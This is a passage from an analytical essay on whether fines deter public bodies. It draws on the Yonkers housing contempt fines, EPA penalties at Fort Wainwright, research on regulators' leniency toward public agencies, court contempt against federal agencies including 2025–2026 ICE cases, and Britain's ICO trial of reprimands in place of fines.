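The city's total fines would have exceeded its entire $337 million annual operating budget on the 22nd day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Delays Fines, Jail Terms in Bitter Yonkers Housing Bias Conflict*. An appeals court suspended the fines on 9 August. By then the city had paid $12,700 and each of the four defiant councilmen $3,500, the Los Angeles Times' *Crippling Fines to Resume* reported. Both sums match seven days of fines. In mid-August the council voted again, with the same result.

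The appeals court then upheld the fines but capped the city's at $1 million a day. On 1 September the Supreme Court suspended the councilmen's penalties but not the city's. The city manager, Neil DeLuca, estimated that Yonkers could be out of business in about 75 days. At the capped rate, 75 more days would have cost roughly $70 million, about a fifth of the annual budget. A state board that already supervised the city's finances had taken over its spending but had no power to pass the ordinance.

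The city soon faced cuts under an emergency plan to reduce rubbish collection, close every public library and park, remove part-time school crossing guards and lay off about 447 workers. Another 1,100 would have lost their jobs over the next four weeks. On 9 September, with the daily fine approaching $1 million, the council passed the ordinance by five votes to two after two of the four defiant councilmen changed sides.

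If the doubling resumed where it had stopped, Yonkers had lost about $1.6 million by then, or half of one percent of its annual budget. That loss cannot have mattered much. The council gave in because of the losses still to come and cuts that every resident could see. This fits Levinson's claim that officials respond to a payment only once it hurts them politically, and Rosenthal's account of how that happens.

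Yonkers is weaker evidence about ordinary fines because the council knew that the penalty was certain and nobody had offered to cover it. A year of fines at $1 million a day would have exceeded the city's annual budget, so even a very small w would have been enough. The fine also stopped as soon as the council obeyed, which took one vote. When a regulator fines a hospital for a leak that happened two years ago, the hospital's managers can do nothing to end the penalty. California's penalties did keep running until the state complied, but complying required a working computer system, which the state could not get by passing a vote.

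The vote came quickly, but the lawsuit went on until 2007, when the city settled by agreeing to build 800 units of public housing in its mostly white areas, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *United States v. Yonkers*.

### Fining the councilmen themselves

The effect of fining an official personally does not depend on how much he cares about the budget. The Yonkers councilmen appealed their own fines, and in January 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Sand should have fined only the city at first, and considered personal penalties only if the city still failed to obey within a reasonable time. The majority did not decide whether local legislators are immune from such penalties.

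Rehnquist reasoned that a councilman who gives in because fines are ruining the city is still weighing one public interest against another, as legislators normally do, whereas personal fines can make him vote to save his own money without considering the public. He also noted that the city had given in while the personal penalties were on hold. In January 1988, the threat of the same doubling fines against the city alone had secured another housing measure within a day.

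Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority was relying on hindsight. The January measure had mostly required the council to accept more than $10 million of federal money. By August many white residents were saying they would rather see the city bankrupt than integrated, and the city's own lawyer could not promise that the council would ever give in. Brennan compared the councilmen to people playing "chicken". Each might want the ordinance to pass but wanted a colleague to cast the deciding vote and face the voters' anger. A fine on the city left them all free to wait, but fining each man made waiting expensive for him without taking money from libraries or rubbish collection.

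Brennan's point about waiting seems right where a council or a committee makes the decision. But the facts do not settle who was right about the fines. The personal fines ran for only a week in August and changed no votes, although $3,500 is not much compared with a political career. They were suspended in September, but the councilmen could not be sure they would stay suspended. When two men changed their votes, they faced both the city's cuts and the threat of personal ruin.

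Personal penalties can also end up costing the public money. In March 1989 the four councilmen voted themselves about $300,000 of city money for their legal costs, and one of them said the bill might reach $600,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

Judges have been more willing to penalise officials who carry out policy than legislators who vote on it. In *McCain v Dinkins*, which concerned New York City's failure to house homeless people as courts had ordered, the judges held individual city officials personally responsible alongside the city. The officials had received proper notice, it was their specific job to make the city comply, and the city could act only through them. Rehnquist's concern about distorting a legislator's vote does not apply to an official whose duty is to carry out an order.

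### Fort Wainwright and the formula for profit

Most regulators cannot double a fine every day, and many have to calculate it from a formula designed for firms. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider the size of the violator's business, the effect of the penalty on that business and the economic benefit of breaking the rule. The last factor is meant to remove any gain from the violation. A company that puts off buying a $10 million filter for five years and earns 8% a year on the money makes about $4.7 million, so a smaller fine would leave it better off than if it had obeyed the law.

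At the end of the 1990s EPA applied this formula to a heating and power plant at Fort Wainwright, an Army base in Fairbanks, Alaska. The Army earns no return on money that Congress never gives it, and it is odd to speak of the size of its business. But if Congress did provide money and the base spent it on barracks, the Army gained the barracks. EPA's appeals board considered whether the formula fits a military base and sent the case back for further proceedings in June 2003, according to the docket for EPA's *U.S. Army, Fort Wainwright Central Heating & Power Plant* (2003). The formula determines only the size of the fine, and a base commander who cannot keep what he saves has no profit for it to remove.

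A Senate committee responded to the proposed fine with a clause that would have required Congress to approve any environmental fine above $1.5 million that state or federal regulators imposed on the military. Lenny Siegel, who ran an email list on military pollution, described the clause and its later weakening in *Fines and Penalties provision compromised further* (2000). The committee evidently thought the fine mattered, as Rosenthal would predict.

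The same base broke different rules two decades later. EPA (2024) announced that the garrison would pay $233,300 for storing hazardous waste without a permit and for other violations that inspectors had found in August 2021. Army garrison commanders usually serve less than three years, so the officer in charge during the inspection had probably left before the Army paid.

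## Why regulators are reluctant to punish other public bodies

A fine deters managers only if they think they might get one. That chance, p in the compliance rule, depends mostly on whether officials at a regulator decide a case is worth bringing. When the offender is another part of government, those officials have several reasons not to bring a case.

The classic account is *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay by the political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, now in National Affairs' archive. It examines the difficulty that arises because one agency often has to change what another does. Unlike red tape and waste, the subjects of most complaints about bureaucracy, this difficulty remains even when every agency is efficient and responsive.

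As Konisky and Teodoro summarise Wilson and Rachal's essay, a public agency has allies among legislators, judges and interest groups. If a regulator presses it, the agency or its allies can seek an exemption through a lawsuit or a new law, at little cost and with a good chance of success. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and suggested that people who want more regulation might have to leave day-to-day operations in private hands.

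Twenty years later, Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, thought the question had become more important because governments were relying more on contractors and partly public organisations.

### The Tellico Dam

The usual example of an agency escaping regulation through its allies is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that builds dams and sells electricity. In the 1970s, while the TVA was building the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, biologists found the snail darter, a small fish then unknown anywhere else, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. The government listed the fish as endangered, and the Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from destroying habitat that a listed species needs.

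The TVA resisted and lost a series of disputes with other agencies and in the courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected the fish even though the dam was nearly complete. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions, and in January 1979 the committee refused one for Tellico. That September Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a clause of a spending bill, and the TVA flooded the valley.

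The TVA case illustrates what a regulator risks by taking on a public body, although it doesn't directly test p because nobody fined the TVA. The officials protecting the fish had the law, the Supreme Court and the exemption committee on their side, but they still lost because the TVA's supporters needed only to win a vote in Congress. Firms also lobby for exemptions and sometimes get them, but a public body's project is already a government project, and the legislators who voted for it want it finished.

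It is unclear how typical Tellico is. The TVA is a huge federal corporation with decades of support in Congress, and it has far more political influence than a town's waterworks. Yet Konisky and Teodoro point out that it is the most frequent subject of the few studies that followed Wilson and Rachal. One of these, by Robert Durant in 1985, found that the TVA had also resisted the clean air and clean water laws, though Durant was ultimately optimistic about government's ability to regulate itself.

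### What punishing costs the regulator

Konisky and Teodoro turned these arguments into a comparison. Tolerating a breach is costly for a regulator, because the pollution continues and the policy is failing. Punishing is costly too. It takes staff and lawyers, and a court or legislature may overturn the penalty, which leaves the regulator with the breach it tried to stop. The regulator punishes when tolerating would cost it more. In symbols, it punishes if

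T > K + q × T

where T is the cost of tolerating the breach, K is the cost of imposing the penalty, and q is the chance that the offender gets the penalty overturned.

Suppose a regulator counts tolerating a sewage leak as a loss of 10 and imposing a penalty as a loss of 6. If the penalty is overturned, the regulator bears both losses. A firm has a 10% chance of getting the penalty overturned, so the expected loss from punishing it is 6 + 1 = 7, and the regulator goes ahead. A city with allies in the state legislature has a 50% chance, so the expected loss from punishing it is 6 + 5 = 11, and the regulator tolerates an identical leak.

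Regulators have more to lose from punishing an agency they rely on. An environmental regulator needs the city's sewage works to keep running and will have to deal with the same managers for years. Public hospitals and utilities often serve people nobody else would serve, so regulators are reluctant to impose fines that would damage those services.

Sympathy also raises K. Several of the scholars Konisky and Teodoro cite found that regulators identify with the managers of public agencies as fellow public servants. An inspector who has spent a career asking a legislature for money may sympathise with a plant manager who asked for new filters and didn't get them.

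Some statutes limit the penalties that a regulator may impose on a public body. The US Justice Department represents most federal agencies in court and has long held that one part of the executive branch cannot sue another, so a federal regulator cannot use its strongest threat, a lawsuit, against another federal agency. Regulators can also choose to be lenient as a policy, as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office did.

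Konisky and Teodoro assume that T is the same whoever commits the breach. This simplifies the model, but the public does not always react equally to breaches by governments and companies. Voters may be angrier at a government that breaks its own rules than at a company that breaks them, which would raise T for public bodies and give the regulator more reason to act. Or the press may find a polluting corporation more newsworthy than a polluting county, which would make T lower for public bodies.

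The comparison also assumes that a penalty ends the breach if it survives appeal. Suppose the penalty has only a 60% chance of working, because a treasury may refund it or the managers may not care much. Even against an offender with a 10% chance of winning an appeal, punishing is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 to the regulator, less than the 6 it costs. A low r or w therefore gives regulators a reason to fine less often, which lowers p.

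### Counting breaches and fines

Until 2015 nearly all the evidence came from case studies. Konisky and Teodoro then compared public and private facilities under the same two American laws. For air pollution they chose power plants and hospitals, which do much the same work whoever owns them, and followed 3,102 power plants (346 public) and 1,009 hospitals (186 public) from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water they studied all 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people (3,797 public) from 2010 to 2013.

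In the study, just over 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking some air rule in a given year, and just over 5% were "high-priority violators", meaning they failed, often persistently, to meet core obligations such as pollution limits. Water utilities averaged 0.15 health violations a year, such as exceeding the limit for a contaminant, and 0.69 monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples or to tell customers about a problem. Monitoring violations are probably the better guide to managers' conduct, because a utility can breach a health limit when its river is unusually dirty.

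Public and private facilities differ in ways besides ownership, so the researchers controlled for other factors. For air, these were whether a facility was a major source of pollution, whether it was a power plant or a hospital, whether it had been in violation the year before, and how often regulators had inspected and sanctioned it. For water, they were the source of the supply, whether the utility bought its water from a wholesaler, its size and age, and its recent violations and sanctions. Both analyses also controlled for the state, the year, and the surrounding county's racial makeup, income, poverty and unemployment.

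| Outcome | Public compared with similar private facilities | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air breach | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
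| Formal action after a water breach | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The percentages for breaches are relative to the average, and some of the averages are low. A 20% higher rate of high-priority air violations means that about six in a hundred public facilities had one in a given year, compared with five in a hundred similar private facilities.

Air pollution regulators issued warnings, orders and other sanctions to public power plants and hospitals almost exactly as often as to private ones, but they were less likely to fine the public ones. Konisky and Teodoro summarize the gap as 20%. In their statistical model it is five percentage points, which implies that regulators fined roughly one in four private offenders and one in five public ones.

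Formal actions against water utilities were uncommon, so a difference of three percentage points is proportionally large. The odds of a formal action were about 22% lower for public utilities, compared with 26% lower odds of a fine for public power plants and hospitals. The main weakness of the water result is its margin of error, which is wide enough to include no difference or even slightly tougher treatment of public utilities. Konisky and Teodoro still count the result as evidence because their data cover almost every large utility in the country. That is a fair defence of a claim about American water regulators in those four years, but the result is too uncertain to show how regulators behave in general.

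### Doubts about the comparison

When Konisky and Teodoro repeated their analysis of air breaches for every type of facility that had to report under the federal air rules, public facilities still had more breaches than private ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of the facilities, which is plausible, since a smelter and an incinerator have little in common. Even so, the evidence is strongest for the industries they originally chose.

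Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec compared public and private water systems in 2008 and concluded that compliance differed little, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec did find several differences, and that the two studies' results broadly agree after allowing for their different methods. They may be right, but two teams studying the same law reached opposite main conclusions, most likely because the effect is modest.

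Most of the public bodies in the data were also local. Towns, counties and special districts owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. The federal government owned only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals. When the researchers split the results by level of government, the findings on enforcement were mixed, probably because the groups were small. The study is therefore good evidence of how American regulators treat cities, but little evidence of how they would treat a national laboratory or a ministry.

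Konisky and Teodoro assume that a fine directly costs a public body as much as it costs a firm, and they never measure how much any fine deters. They found that public bodies broke the rules more often and paid fines less often, but public managers also have more trouble getting money to comply, which could produce the extra breaches even if regulators fined everyone equally. The assumption of equal fines also fits poorly with research they cite, which found that courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned offenders. If so, public bodies face smaller fines as well as a lower chance of being fined.

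The 20% figure probably understates the gap in p because it covers only facilities that regulators had already recorded as breaking the rules, whereas p also depends on the chance that anyone notices a breach. Congress's auditors found in 2011 that states were underreporting water violations to the Environmental Protection Agency. The auditors identified no systematic bias, but Konisky and Teodoro suspect that any bias would hide violations by public utilities. For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro tried simpler models that correct for undetected breaches and got similar results.

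The data also don't show why regulators are lenient, because a regulator who fears an appeal to the legislature and one who feels sorry for the plant manager will both issue fewer fines. The remedy depends on the reason. A regulator who fears being overruled needs better legal protection, whereas sympathy might call for moving the decision to someone who has never worked with the offender.

### Judges and disobedient agencies

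Courts offer a useful test of whether fellow-feeling explains the reluctance to punish public bodies. Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, belong to a separate branch of government and do not depend on agencies for promotion. When an agency disobeys their orders, judges have as good a reason to punish it as anyone in government.

Courts can hold anyone who disobeys a court order in contempt. A judge can fine or jail offenders until they obey, make them compensate the other side, or punish them for disobedience that is already over. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, Parrillo (2018) investigated what happens when a federal agency disobeys a court order. The Supreme Court had issued no opinions on the subject, so he and his research team searched lower-court opinions, as well as docket sheets going back to about 1990. They then read unpublished briefs and orders in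 the cases that came closest to serious punishment.

People asked judges to hold federal agencies or officials in contempt about once a week. Parrillo found 82 suits in which a judge held an agency or official in contempt, although higher courts overturned some of the findings. Judges tried to fine the agency itself 13 times. Higher courts or other supervising bodies blocked ten of those fines, sometimes within days or hours of the deadline. The other three were tiny, and nobody appealed them.

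Judges have also rarely punished individual officials. In four cases they jailed an official or credibly threatened to, and nobody spent more than a few hours in custody. In 1951 an appeals court came within two days of jailing the Secretary of Commerce, who was using every tactic he could to avoid complying with a judgment. The Supreme Court repeatedly delayed the punishment, and the people who had won the judgment then settled for much less. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, accusing his colleagues of being unwilling to punish a lawbreaking government. Judges imposed personal fines in nine cases. Only three of these fines stood in cases where the agency really had disobeyed, and they ranged from $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars. Governments almost always cover such costs for their staff, so the officials may not have paid even these fines themselves.

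Judges are much harsher with companies and state agencies than with federal agencies. One judge threatened to fine IBM $150,000 a day, about 5% of its average daily earnings, for withholding documents. In 1982 an appeals court upheld fines of $10,000 a day against Pennsylvania's welfare department, which paid over $1.2 million and never got it back. Parrillo found that courts fined state agencies less often than companies but much more often than federal agencies.

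He explains judges' leniency with reasons much like the regulator's. Judges rarely know whether an agency's excuses about money and staff are genuine, because the law limits how far they can look into its internal workings. They also struggle to identify the person responsible in a large agency. Jailing its head or cutting its budget could disrupt work unrelated to the case, and a fine leaves it with less money to obey the order. A judge can depend on an agency as much as a regulator does, and the agency can appeal to a higher court that has the same worries. Judges are not civil servants but still hold back, so sympathy among civil servants cannot fully explain the leniency public bodies receive.

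Higher courts have also avoided ruling that such fines are illegal. They usually find a narrow fault in the case instead, so agencies cannot be certain that the next judge's fine will be overturned. Parrillo suggests that this uncertainty is useful because people tend to give too much weight to unlikely but vivid events such as going to jail. In the compliance rule, p is the chance that managers expect, which may be higher than the actual chance.

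Agencies usually obey court orders in the end, and some that had been ignoring an order complied quickly once a judge merely threatened contempt. Parrillo attributes this to shame. Officials and their lawyers work among people who think that governments must obey courts, and a contempt finding damages their standing with those people. He warned that this could stop working if findings became common enough to make disobedience look normal, or if politics became so partisan that officials felt no shame at a finding their own side rejected.

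### Contempt in 2025 and 2026

Both of Parrillo's conditions have since come closer to being met. On 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, barred the government from sending groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador under an eighteenth-century law. Two planeloads went anyway, and the men spent months in a Salvadoran prison. Boasberg began an inquiry into whether officials had committed criminal contempt, but in April 2026 a divided panel of three appeals judges ordered him to end it. Lederman (2026) argued in *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* that the ruling effectively condoned a plan by senior Justice Department officials to disable judicial review.

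The full appeals court heard the case for three hours in September, and many of its judges seemed sceptical of the government's position, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). The government denies violating the order. The judges did not say when they would rule. Eighteen months after the flights, the courts had still not settled whether a judge may investigate, and had not reached the question of punishment.

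A conviction for criminal contempt might not last, because it is a federal crime and the president can pardon it, as The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven't Used Yet* pointed out. Civil contempt, in which the penalty stops when the offender obeys, needs no prosecution, and the president cannot pardon it.

A civil fine appeared to work at once in a Minnesota case. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had released Rigoberto Soto Jimenez in Texas without his identity documents, although a court had ordered it to fly him back to Minnesota. On 18 February 2026 Judge Laura Provinzino held the government's lawyer, Matthew Isihara, in contempt and ordered him to pay $500 a day from the next day until ICE returned the documents. Isihara was an Army lawyer on loan to the Justice Department. CBS News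 quoted a complaint in the case that the government kept blaming staff shortages "again, and again, and again". ICE had failed to carry out the judge's earlier order for nine days, but it complied the day after the hearing, according to Lawfare, a legal news site.

The sum was trivial beside ICE's budget, so the money cannot have moved the agency. It probably responded to the threat to Isihara, a lawyer with colleagues and a professional reputation. But Isihara did not run ICE, and that kind of unfairness makes judges reluctant to punish individuals. The Justice Department appealed, arguing in a brief quoted by Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Says Its Lawyers Can't Guarantee Agency Follows Court Orders* that its lawyers do not "personally guarantee" an agency's compliance. The department was still pressing the appeal in October, when *Judge's contempt order against fill-in lawyer was 'entirely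 improper'* (Naham, 2026) reported its arguments.

The quick result in one man's case did not change ICE's wider conduct. By late October, its officers were re-arresting immigrants at the doors of a federal building in Minnesota as soon as judges ordered their release, and ICE faced another contempt threat, according to MPR News' *Judge threatens ICE with contempt, sanctions in Minnesota re-arrest case* (2026).

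Judges elsewhere continued to hold officials in contempt. An Iowa judge held an ICE officer in contempt for "astonishing conduct" (Kauffman, 2026, *Iowa judges take ICE to task for violating court orders*). A Louisiana judge held Vernon Liggins, the former acting head of ICE's Maryland office, in contempt and found that he had knowingly violated an order (Nolan, 2026, *Louisiana judge holds ICE official in contempt*).

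In Maryland, Judge Stephanie Gallagher held the government in contempt in September for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker to El Salvador in violation of three court orders. It was the second contempt finding in the lawsuit and the second time the government had deported him. Lotz (2026), in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*, reported that Gallagher ordered the government to bring him back and return his property, but did not mention a fine. Mitchell (2026), in *YES!! Court Charges ICE, Blanche with Contempt*, a lawyer's newsletter, described a Colorado contempt finding in November against ICE executives and other senior officials, who had already corrected the conduct.

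A handful of news reports about one area of law thus yield five findings in a single year. Parrillo's search covered every federal agency and several decades and found 82. Gallagher is a Trump appointee, so the judges don't simply divide by party. But the government has repeatedly disobeyed orders in the same lawsuit and readily called them unlawful, which suggests that a finding without a penalty now carries less shame than it did when Parrillo wrote.

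### The invented case with all three premises

The invented case can now include the reluctance to punish. If regulators fine public bodies a fifth less often than firms, as they did for air pollution, p falls from 30% to 24%. With r still at 0.2 and w at 0.5, the expected loss is

0.24 × 50 million × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.2 million

To get the 10 million safety measure built, the regulator would need a fine of about 417 million, more than eight times the original.

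This is the smallest of the three reductions, and by itself it would leave the fine large enough to deter. The reduction may be far greater for national agencies. Three fines survived in 82 suits with a contempt finding, a rate of under 4%. At that rate, the expected loss from a 50 million fine would be about 1.8 million, even for an agency that paid the whole fine itself and minded the loss as much as a firm would.

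Becker proposed making up for a low probability of punishment (p) with a larger fine (F). But a regulator fining a public body has to consider that someone is more likely to overturn a larger fine, so raising F tends to lower p. Legislators who would ignore a fine of 50 million on a city or a ministry will hear about one of 417 million, and the body has every reason to ask them for help. The proposed fine at Fort Wainwright led a Senate committee to side with the military.

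## Britain's trial of reprimands instead of fines

Regulators that are lenient with public bodies tend not to publicize it, but Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced its leniency in advance, tested it in a two-year trial and published a review of the results.

In an open letter on the ICO's website in June 2022, John Edwards, who had become Information Commissioner that January, said he would fine public bodies only in "the most egregious cases". Otherwise he would use his other powers, chiefly the reprimand, a published formal finding of a breach that carries no payment. He doubted that large fines deterred public bodies as much as companies, because no shareholders or directors felt the loss. He added that fines came straight out of the budget for services, and that the people whose data had leaked often relied on those services, so they were in effect "punished twice".

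In return for issuing reprimands instead of fines, Edwards expected senior leaders to put time, money and staff into data protection, and said he would reconsider the trial if they didn't.

### Punished twice

Edwards's point about shareholders and directors is the claim that w is low. The other two reasons, that a fine harms services and punishes people twice, hold only if the public body loses the money, which it doesn't if a treasury refunds the fine.

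Officials' later comments to the ICO suggest that this varies a good deal. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, thought a fine would not have directly affected its front-line services, because it has to serve everyone who qualifies and its money ultimately comes from the Treasury. One data protection officer said that fines on central departments are "recycled" within government. Fines on the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland go to the Treasury in London and do not come back. So r is probably low for the benefits department and close to 1 for a devolved government. A fine punishes victims twice mainly where r is high, which is also where it is most likely to deter.

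The effect of a fine also depends on the size of the agency's budget. A fine of £350,000 would hurt a small hospital trust but would hardly affect the Ministry of Defence, which has a budget of tens of billions of pounds.

Edwards also considers only the victims of past breaches, not the people whom fines might protect from future ones. If fining one hospital made ten others look after their records, patients at those ten would gain. The objection is therefore strong only if fines deter very little, which is disputed. Some data protection officers proposed ways around it, such as spending the proceeds of fines on data protection in public bodies, or fining a public body unless it could show that it had taken steps to fix the problem. The second idea resembles California's offer to refund counties that did their part on the computer system.

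### More reprimands, smaller fines

Between July 2022 and June 2024 the ICO issued 77 reprimands, 60 of them to public bodies. It had issued 39 to public bodies in the previous two years, which the pandemic disrupted, and 15 in the two years before that. The most common fault, in 21 cases, was disclosing someone's personal data to a third party without authority. In four of those cases, staff had sent a group email that showed every recipient the others' addresses.

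The ICO also listed twelve cases in which the policy had reduced a fine or replaced it with a reprimand. These are the four fines and the five largest sums it waived:

| Public body | What went wrong | Fine without the policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police Service of Northern Ireland | Published details of its workforce in a spreadsheet | £5.6 million | £750,000 fine |
| Tavistock and Portman NHS trust | Group email revealed sensitive data | £784,800 | £78,400 fine |
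| Ministry of Defence | Group email revealed Afghans seeking evacuation | £700,000 | £350,000 fine |
| Cabinet Office | Published home addresses of people receiving honours | £500,000 | £50,000 fine |
| Department for Education | Third party used pupils' records commercially | £10.03 million | Reprimand |
| Hackney council, London | Attackers encrypted 440,000 files | £1.35 million | Reprimand |
| Electoral Commission | Attackers reached data on about 44 million people | £1 million (estimate) | Reprimand |
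| Sussex Police and Surrey Police | Phone app recorded all calls | £1 million each | Reprimands |

The fines in all twelve cases came to £1.2 million, compared with the £23.2 million the ICO estimated they would have been without the policy. That estimate is uncertain, because the Department for Education accounts for 43% of it and the bodies could have argued the sums down before paying. The ICO also included three cases that it concluded after the trial ended, involving Northern Ireland's police, Hackney and the Electoral Commission. Excluding them, the fines total about £478,000, compared with £15.3 million without the policy.

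On either count, the ICO gave up at least 94% of the money. A cut that size would reduce the 50 million fine in the invented case to about 3 million at most, and the expected loss to less than 1 million, even for a body with r and w of 1. If fines had done much to deter British public bodies, their compliance ought to have slipped.

### What the reviewers heard

The ICO's economists looked for signs of this mostly by asking people. Their main survey, in July 2024, had 34 responses. They excluded twelve from outside central government, which left 22 data protection officers, 14 in central government and eight in the devolved administrations. They surveyed departmental chief operating officers five times and got at most 11 replies, with two in the last round. They also held a workshop with 20 officers, interviewed three organisations, met 72 people from public bodies in the devolved nations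 and collected informal comments from 29 officers.

Reprimands got leaders' attention in central government. Most of the 22 officers thought them an effective deterrent, and one said that senior managers "don't want to be named and shamed". One reprimand also produced general deterrence without a fine. After the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to black out personal details in a document, seven of the ten departments that answered a follow-up survey changed their own procedures.

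Reprimands may still have got some of their force from fines. The same officer who mentioned naming and shaming thought it helpful that the ICO had fined some bodies, because the risk of a fine remained. Another officer found it useful to learn how large a fine the ICO would otherwise have imposed, since managers could grasp a real figure better than an abstract threat.

The officers were less sure that compliance had improved. Eight of the 22 thought the ICO's increased contact with their departments had improved it, and eight saw no change. Ten said their department had introduced or improved procedures because of the policy. The share reporting high or moderate support from senior leaders rose from 78% in 2022 to 86% in 2024, but in a group of 22 that is about two people. Four officers thought the policy had reduced their influence, and three thought it had increased it.

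Views of the policy were worse outside central government, where the officers who had found it harder to argue for resources worked. One had avoided telling colleagues about the policy, because staff who believed they could be fined took more care. Another, in policing, said that senior people now saw data protection as easier and less important. A health trust thought the policy had done "more harm than good". Even in central government, one officer described getting action as "an uphill battle", since the department's lawyers were advising that the ICO was unlikely to act. ICO staff noticed that public bodies reporting a breach often mentioned early in the conversation that the policy protected them from a fine.

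This is some of the better evidence that fines had some force. It comes from data protection officers, who have a stake in the answer because they matter more in an organisation that fears the regulator. But the officer who kept quiet about the policy acted on the belief that fines mattered, which is more persuasive than merely stating it. Even so, senior managers may not have feared losing the money itself.

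The figures on breaches are also hard to interpret. Reports of data breaches from the public sector rose by 5% in the first year of the trial and by a further 19% in the second. Central government, where the ICO had concentrated its efforts, was the only part of the public sector where reports did not rise in both years. The increases elsewhere could reflect badly on the policy, but they could also reflect more attacks or more honest reporting, since public bodies have to report breaches themselves. The monthly count had ranged from 265 to 524 since 2021, and the ICO had never expected to be able to trace changes in these figures to the trial.

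### Why the trial cannot settle the question

The trial had no control group of similar public bodies still facing full fines, because the policy covered the whole public sector at once.

The trial also changed two things at once. The ICO cut fines across the public sector, but only central government got the extra meetings, surveys and briefings for senior officials. For councils and hospitals, the main change was the weaker threat of fines. Their gloomier answers fit the idea that fines had deterred them to some extent. The answers would also fit if central departments had never had much to fear from fines, because the Treasury funds them anyway.

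The two-year trial was too short to show the policy's effect, because many of the breaches the ICO dealt with during it had happened earlier, including Hackney's in 2020. The first survey, meant to record the starting point, took place in November 2022, five months after the policy began. Most respondents were data protection officers, who know the rules well but rarely control the budget, so the reviewers learned about managers' priorities secondhand.

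The economists who reviewed the trial had not designed or run it, and they published much that was unflattering to it. But they worked for the organisation whose head had staked his reputation on the trial. They were also questioning people whom that organisation regulates, and a department has little reason to tell its regulator that it needs bigger fines.

### What other European countries do

Comparing countries might reveal more. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets each country decide whether and how much its regulator may fine public bodies, as does the later AI Act. The reviewers found that 37% of GDPR regulators impose no fines on public bodies, 33% impose reduced ones and 27% treat public bodies like anyone else. Countries that treat public bodies like anyone else include Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal, while those that treat them differently include France,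 Germany, Ireland and Spain.

By 2023, regulators in 24 countries had imposed 191 fines on public and educational bodies, totalling a little over €24 million, or about €126,000 each on average. The largest, €4.3 million, was against Portugal's national statistics institute over its 2021 census. The institute had not told people that questions about religion and health were voluntary, had let data leave Europe without enough protection, and had not assessed the risks first.

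The ICO compared the countries' rules but not their results, so it is unknown whether Dutch public bodies look after data better than French ones. Comparing results would be hard because countries differ in how readily they report breaches, but it would at least include public bodies that face full fines. The reviewers found no clear pattern in why countries had chosen their rules.

Unlike in most lenient countries, the choice to spare public bodies in Britain was made by the regulator, the ICO, after Parliament had allowed fines on them. The ICO also rarely fines anyone. It issued two fines under the British version of the GDPR in 2024–25, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 250 (Erdos 2025, *How Exposed?*). Both countries have special rules for public bodies, so a regulator can spare them and still fine companies often.

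### The policy becomes permanent

In December 2024 Edwards decided to continue the approach. In *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024), he pointed to changes that had followed reprimands, such as a hospital trust that stopped sending sensitive information in bulk emails. He also conceded that public bodies outside central government knew little about the reprimands, and promised clearer rules on when he would issue fines.

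Under the ICO's *Public sector approach*, introduced in November 2025, a breach may count as egregious if it put people at high risk of harm, if the public body acted deliberately or was highly negligent, or if it had broken similar rules before. The ICO works out the fine by its usual method and may then reduce it, as long as it is still "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The policy does not cover charities or parish councils, but the ICO accepts that a fine might damage their services in much the same way and says it takes this into account under its general guidance on fines.

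Edwards defended the policy in the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) by arguing that public bodies are accountable in ways that companies are not. He could go to senior officials, involve a parliamentary committee or take a matter to Parliament, and he thought these routes often achieved more than a fine. He cited the ICO's work with Scottish councils on people's requests to see the data held about them. Almost half of the councils now complied at least 90% of the time. That may be an improvement, but Edwards gave no starting figure.

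Critics had been complaining about reprimands since the trial. Computer Weekly's *ICO under fire for taking limited action over serious data breaches* described two that lawyers thought far too mild. An officer at Thames Valley Police had disclosed information that let suspected criminals learn a witness's address, and the witness had to move house. At a prison, 14 bags of confidential papers, including prisoners' medical details, lay in an unsecured area for 18 days, and staff saw prisoners openly reading them. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor, pointed out that a reprimand creates no enforceable duty, so the ICO would have to begin a new case if the police ignored it. Another lawyer, James Kelliher, said that nobody checked whether public bodies made the recommended changes. The ICO does ask them to report back within three to six months.

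Edwards replied that he would rather public bodies spent the money on training and fixing the fault. That is reasonable if a body intends to fix the fault, but one that doesn't can keep the money and ignore the advice.

### The Afghan spreadsheet

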